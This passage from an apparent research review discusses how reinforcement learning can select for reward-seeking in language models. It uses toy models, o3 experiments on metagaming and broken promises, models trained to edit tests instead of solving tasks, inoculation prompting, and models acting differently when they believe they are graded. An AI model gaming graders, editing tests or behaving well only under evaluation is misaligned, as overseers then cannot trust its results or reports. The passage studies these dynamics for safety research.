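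Later alignment training had uneven effects. Between the end of the RL run and the released model, the share of cases with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible programming task. On the task with regulatory reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest on that task, or had learned to be honest only when graded and stopped writing about the grader.

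Deliberately rewarding models for cheating has a stronger effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks, where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark's group then gave both models documents about list-building style. One, a version of gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, a version of Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

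### Why variety might help reward-seeking

RL can make a trait more common even if the reward does not target it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In RL, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If attempts that mention the grader score better on average than those that do not, mentioning the grader becomes more common. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes Soubki and colleagues observed in language models during RL.

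The toy model in *Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to many training environments at once. In each attempt at a task, the language model either seeks reward or follows a local rule, such as a habit that suits one kind of programming problem. Either approach can eventually reach a 100% success rate, and each improves faster the more often it is used. Practice in one environment can also carry over to others.

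A simplified version with invented numbers shows how variety enters. Let p be the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, and g how much higher the success rate of reward-seeking attempts is than that of the others. For a simple policy that follows the gradient of average reward, p grows while it is small at a rate of about

dp/dt = p² × g.

One factor of p appears because the policy seldom tries a rare approach, and the other because a given change in the policy's preferences changes a small probability only slightly. With both factors, 1/p falls by g in each unit of training. An approach that starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore becomes common only once g, summed over training, reaches roughly 1,000.

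Training in a single environment gives only a limited push toward reward-seeking, because the local rule improves until reward-seeking has no advantage over it. Suppose this push totals 10. If there are N environments, and a tenth of the push in each carries over to every other while the local rules don't carry over at all, the total push in each environment is 10 × (1 + 0.1 × (N − 1)).

| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Push needed | Environments needed |
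|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 991 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,991 |

If reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it needs about ten times as many environments to win. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship, roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. In simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and similarity, reward-seeking still increased with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred to other environments at least as well as the direct skills did. Reward-seeking can also win without any initial advantage if the model improves at it faster than at the local rules.

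A fixed training budget could strengthen the effect of variety, because adding environments leaves less practice for each. A rule that works in only one environment would then improve slowly, while a strategy that works in all of them would still benefit from the whole budget. Such arguments are qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, aims to make them testable by measurement. It introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a formal framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several RL pipelines.

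The results on o3 cannot show whether variety favours reward-seeking, because the researchers varied the amount of training but not its diversity. *Physics of RL* outlines a more direct test. Experimenters would fine-tune a language model so that reasoning about the grader gives it a known advantage, and set how often it reasons that way at the start. They would then run RL on different numbers of environments. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should need less of a head start as the number of environments grows.

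Even if variety does favour reward-seeking, designers should not necessarily make training less varied. "Go right" is a local rule, and placing coins at random removes it by favouring a strategy that works on every level. "Do what the user asks" works in every environment, as reward-seeking does, but the toy model omits this option because it compares reward-seeking only with local rules. A reader of *Physics of RL* similarly argued that arithmetic generalises well and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore eliminate narrow proxies and leave two general strategies that earn the same reward.

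### How starting tendencies grow

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that when two strategies earn the same reward, which one a model adopts depends on its prior tendencies as well as on selection by reward. The research group Geodesic examines the role of these tendencies in a toy model with a single task.

In this model, a policy chooses among a few strategies, and the probability of choosing each depends on a preference score. RL changes the score of strategy i at the rate

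p(i) × (r(i) − r̄),

where p(i) is the probability of strategy i, r(i) its reward and r̄ the average reward over all strategies. If two strategies earn the same reward, the second factor is the same for both. The first factor is larger for the one that the policy already uses more often, so its score rises faster and its lead grows. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect and proves that the ratio between the two probabilities keeps increasing as long as some worse strategy remains.

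To see how large the effect can be, suppose a policy fails 90% of the time at first. It succeeds either by pursuing the intended goal or by reward-seeking. Both kinds of success earn 1 point, and failure earns 0. The table shows the formula's results for four starting points, once training has reduced failures to 1%.

| Intended goal at the start | Reward-seeking at the start | Intended goal at the end | Reward-seeking at the end |
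|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| 6% | 4% | 91.5% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 4% | 6% | 7.5% | 91.5% |

The runs in the second and fourth rows have the same success rate throughout training but end with opposite goals, so someone watching only the reward could not tell them apart.

Rats in the dual-solution tasks, by contrast, often started with a place strategy and later switched to a turn strategy, so a strategy they used less at first could overtake the other. This is probably because every successful run gave a rat practice at both strategies, whichever one had guided its choice. In Geodesic's model, a strategy gains from success only when the policy uses it.

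When training uses small samples of attempts, the outcome depends partly on chance. Geodesic's simulated runs often ended with different strategies even when they began with the same probabilities, because whichever strategy happened to come up in the first few samples gained an advantage. A favourable start therefore makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee it, especially when the updates are large and the samples are small.

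A good start also gives much weaker protection when the reward is faulty. In another version, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and cheating always does. A policy that rarely cheats at first learns to work honestly, and its reward levels off near 0.8. But if training follows the exact gradient for long enough, the policy always ends up cheating. How long this takes depends on how rarely it cheated at first.

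Geodesic presents these results as aids to intuition rather than as evidence about real language models. The model has only one task, so it cannot show how starting tendencies interact with variety. Geodesic also cites Barzdukas and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to have a known mixture of tendencies and found that RL could produce similar patterns. Those models were also artificial, and a real model's tendencies before RL are harder to establish.

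### Acting before and during RL

If starting tendencies matter this much, designers have reason to influence them before RL begins. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that RL can evaluate only the motivations a model tries. One proposal is to include more text about well-behaved AI systems in pretraining, so that the model starts RL more inclined to act like them. In Geodesic's model, this would help most where the intended goal and reward-seeking earn the same reward. Where cheating earns more, it would only delay reward-seeking.

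The experiments on o3 indirectly support the idea that text can have such an effect. Documents that described a grader's preferences, without showing how any model behaved, cut the rate of broken promises to 9%. But these documents changed what the model believed would earn reward, and text meant to make a model honest whatever it believes about its grader would have to change something else. The experiments also suggest how such text could seem to work when it hadn't. A reward-seeker might learn from it that graders value honesty, and would then behave well for as long as it believed this.

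*Inoculation prompting* is used during RL. Suppose some programming tasks have faulty tests that a model can pass by cheating. The designers add an instruction to these tasks that permits or even requests the cheat, then leave it out when they deploy the model. A model that cheats during training is then following instructions, so the reward no longer teaches it to defy its designers. This is meant to make the cheating generalise less. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests also marking all training of this kind with a special label. Pretraining text could then explain that the assistant sometimes has to pursue reward ruthlessly in such exercises, and that this is not part of its general character. These suggestions are untested.

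Inoculation prompting is somewhat like blocking. Once a rat has learned that a lamp predicts food, it learns little about a poster beside the lamp. Similarly, an instruction that already accounts for the cheating might leave the model little to learn about cheating in general. This is only an analogy, and it does not come from the research on inoculation prompting, but it leads to a prediction. A lamp blocks learning about a poster only if the rat has learned about the lamp first, so an instruction should offer little protection if the model does not yet follow instructions of that kind. It should offer more protection the more reliably the model follows them.

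According to Højmark and colleagues, inoculation prompting can partly reduce the conflict between rewarded and intended behaviour but can still lead to unwanted generalisation. They cite work by Dubiński and colleagues on behaviour that returns when its trigger reappears. A model that has learned to cheat when given permission may cheat again when its instructions contain something that resembles that permission.

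The method is also less suited to reward-seeking under a correct reward, because there is no visible misbehaviour to request. Designers could tell the model to aim for the highest score, and an obedient model would do so because it was told to. But a reward-seeker would behave the same way and earn the same reward, so the model's starting tendencies would again determine whether training strengthened obedience or reward-seeking.

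### What sets these models apart from rats

A rat starts its first trial with inborn tendencies and some experience of moving around. A language model starts RL with strategies learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and RL may do more to select among them than to create new ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that RL can train a model to use different strategies from pretraining for different problems. A language model may therefore pursue the intended goal on one kind of task and seek reward on another. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks. For the same reason, their results on programming may not hold for conversation.

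Language models also have information about their own training, and can use it to choose the behaviour they expect graders to approve, as the model did when it sided with users. A rat cannot recognise a probe trial as an experiment and choose the arm that will make it look like a place learner. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated depends on what is at stake. When they told o3 that a high score on a test would block its deployment, its remarks about being evaluated became more common during training. When they told it that a low score would block deployment, these remarks did not increase in the same way. A probe that works on a rat because the rat cannot know its purpose may therefore fail on a language model unless the test is designed to hide that purpose.

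Some experiments are also far easier with language models than with animals, because people can state goals to a model in words. To test whether a rat runs for the food, Kosaki and colleagues had to feed the rat until it was full, while researchers can use documents to tell a model directly that its grader's preferences differ from what it assumed. The model's own statements about its goals are of limited use. Højmark and colleagues report that monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the task did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

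A goal stated in words can also cover tasks that have nothing else in common. "Do what the grader rewards" applies equally to a programming problem, an essay and a safety test, including kinds of test the model has never seen. In Højmark's experiments, the late version of o3 applied what it had learned about its grader to both quotation marks and broken promises. By contrast, "turn right" applies only at a junction, and "go to the corner" only in a maze.
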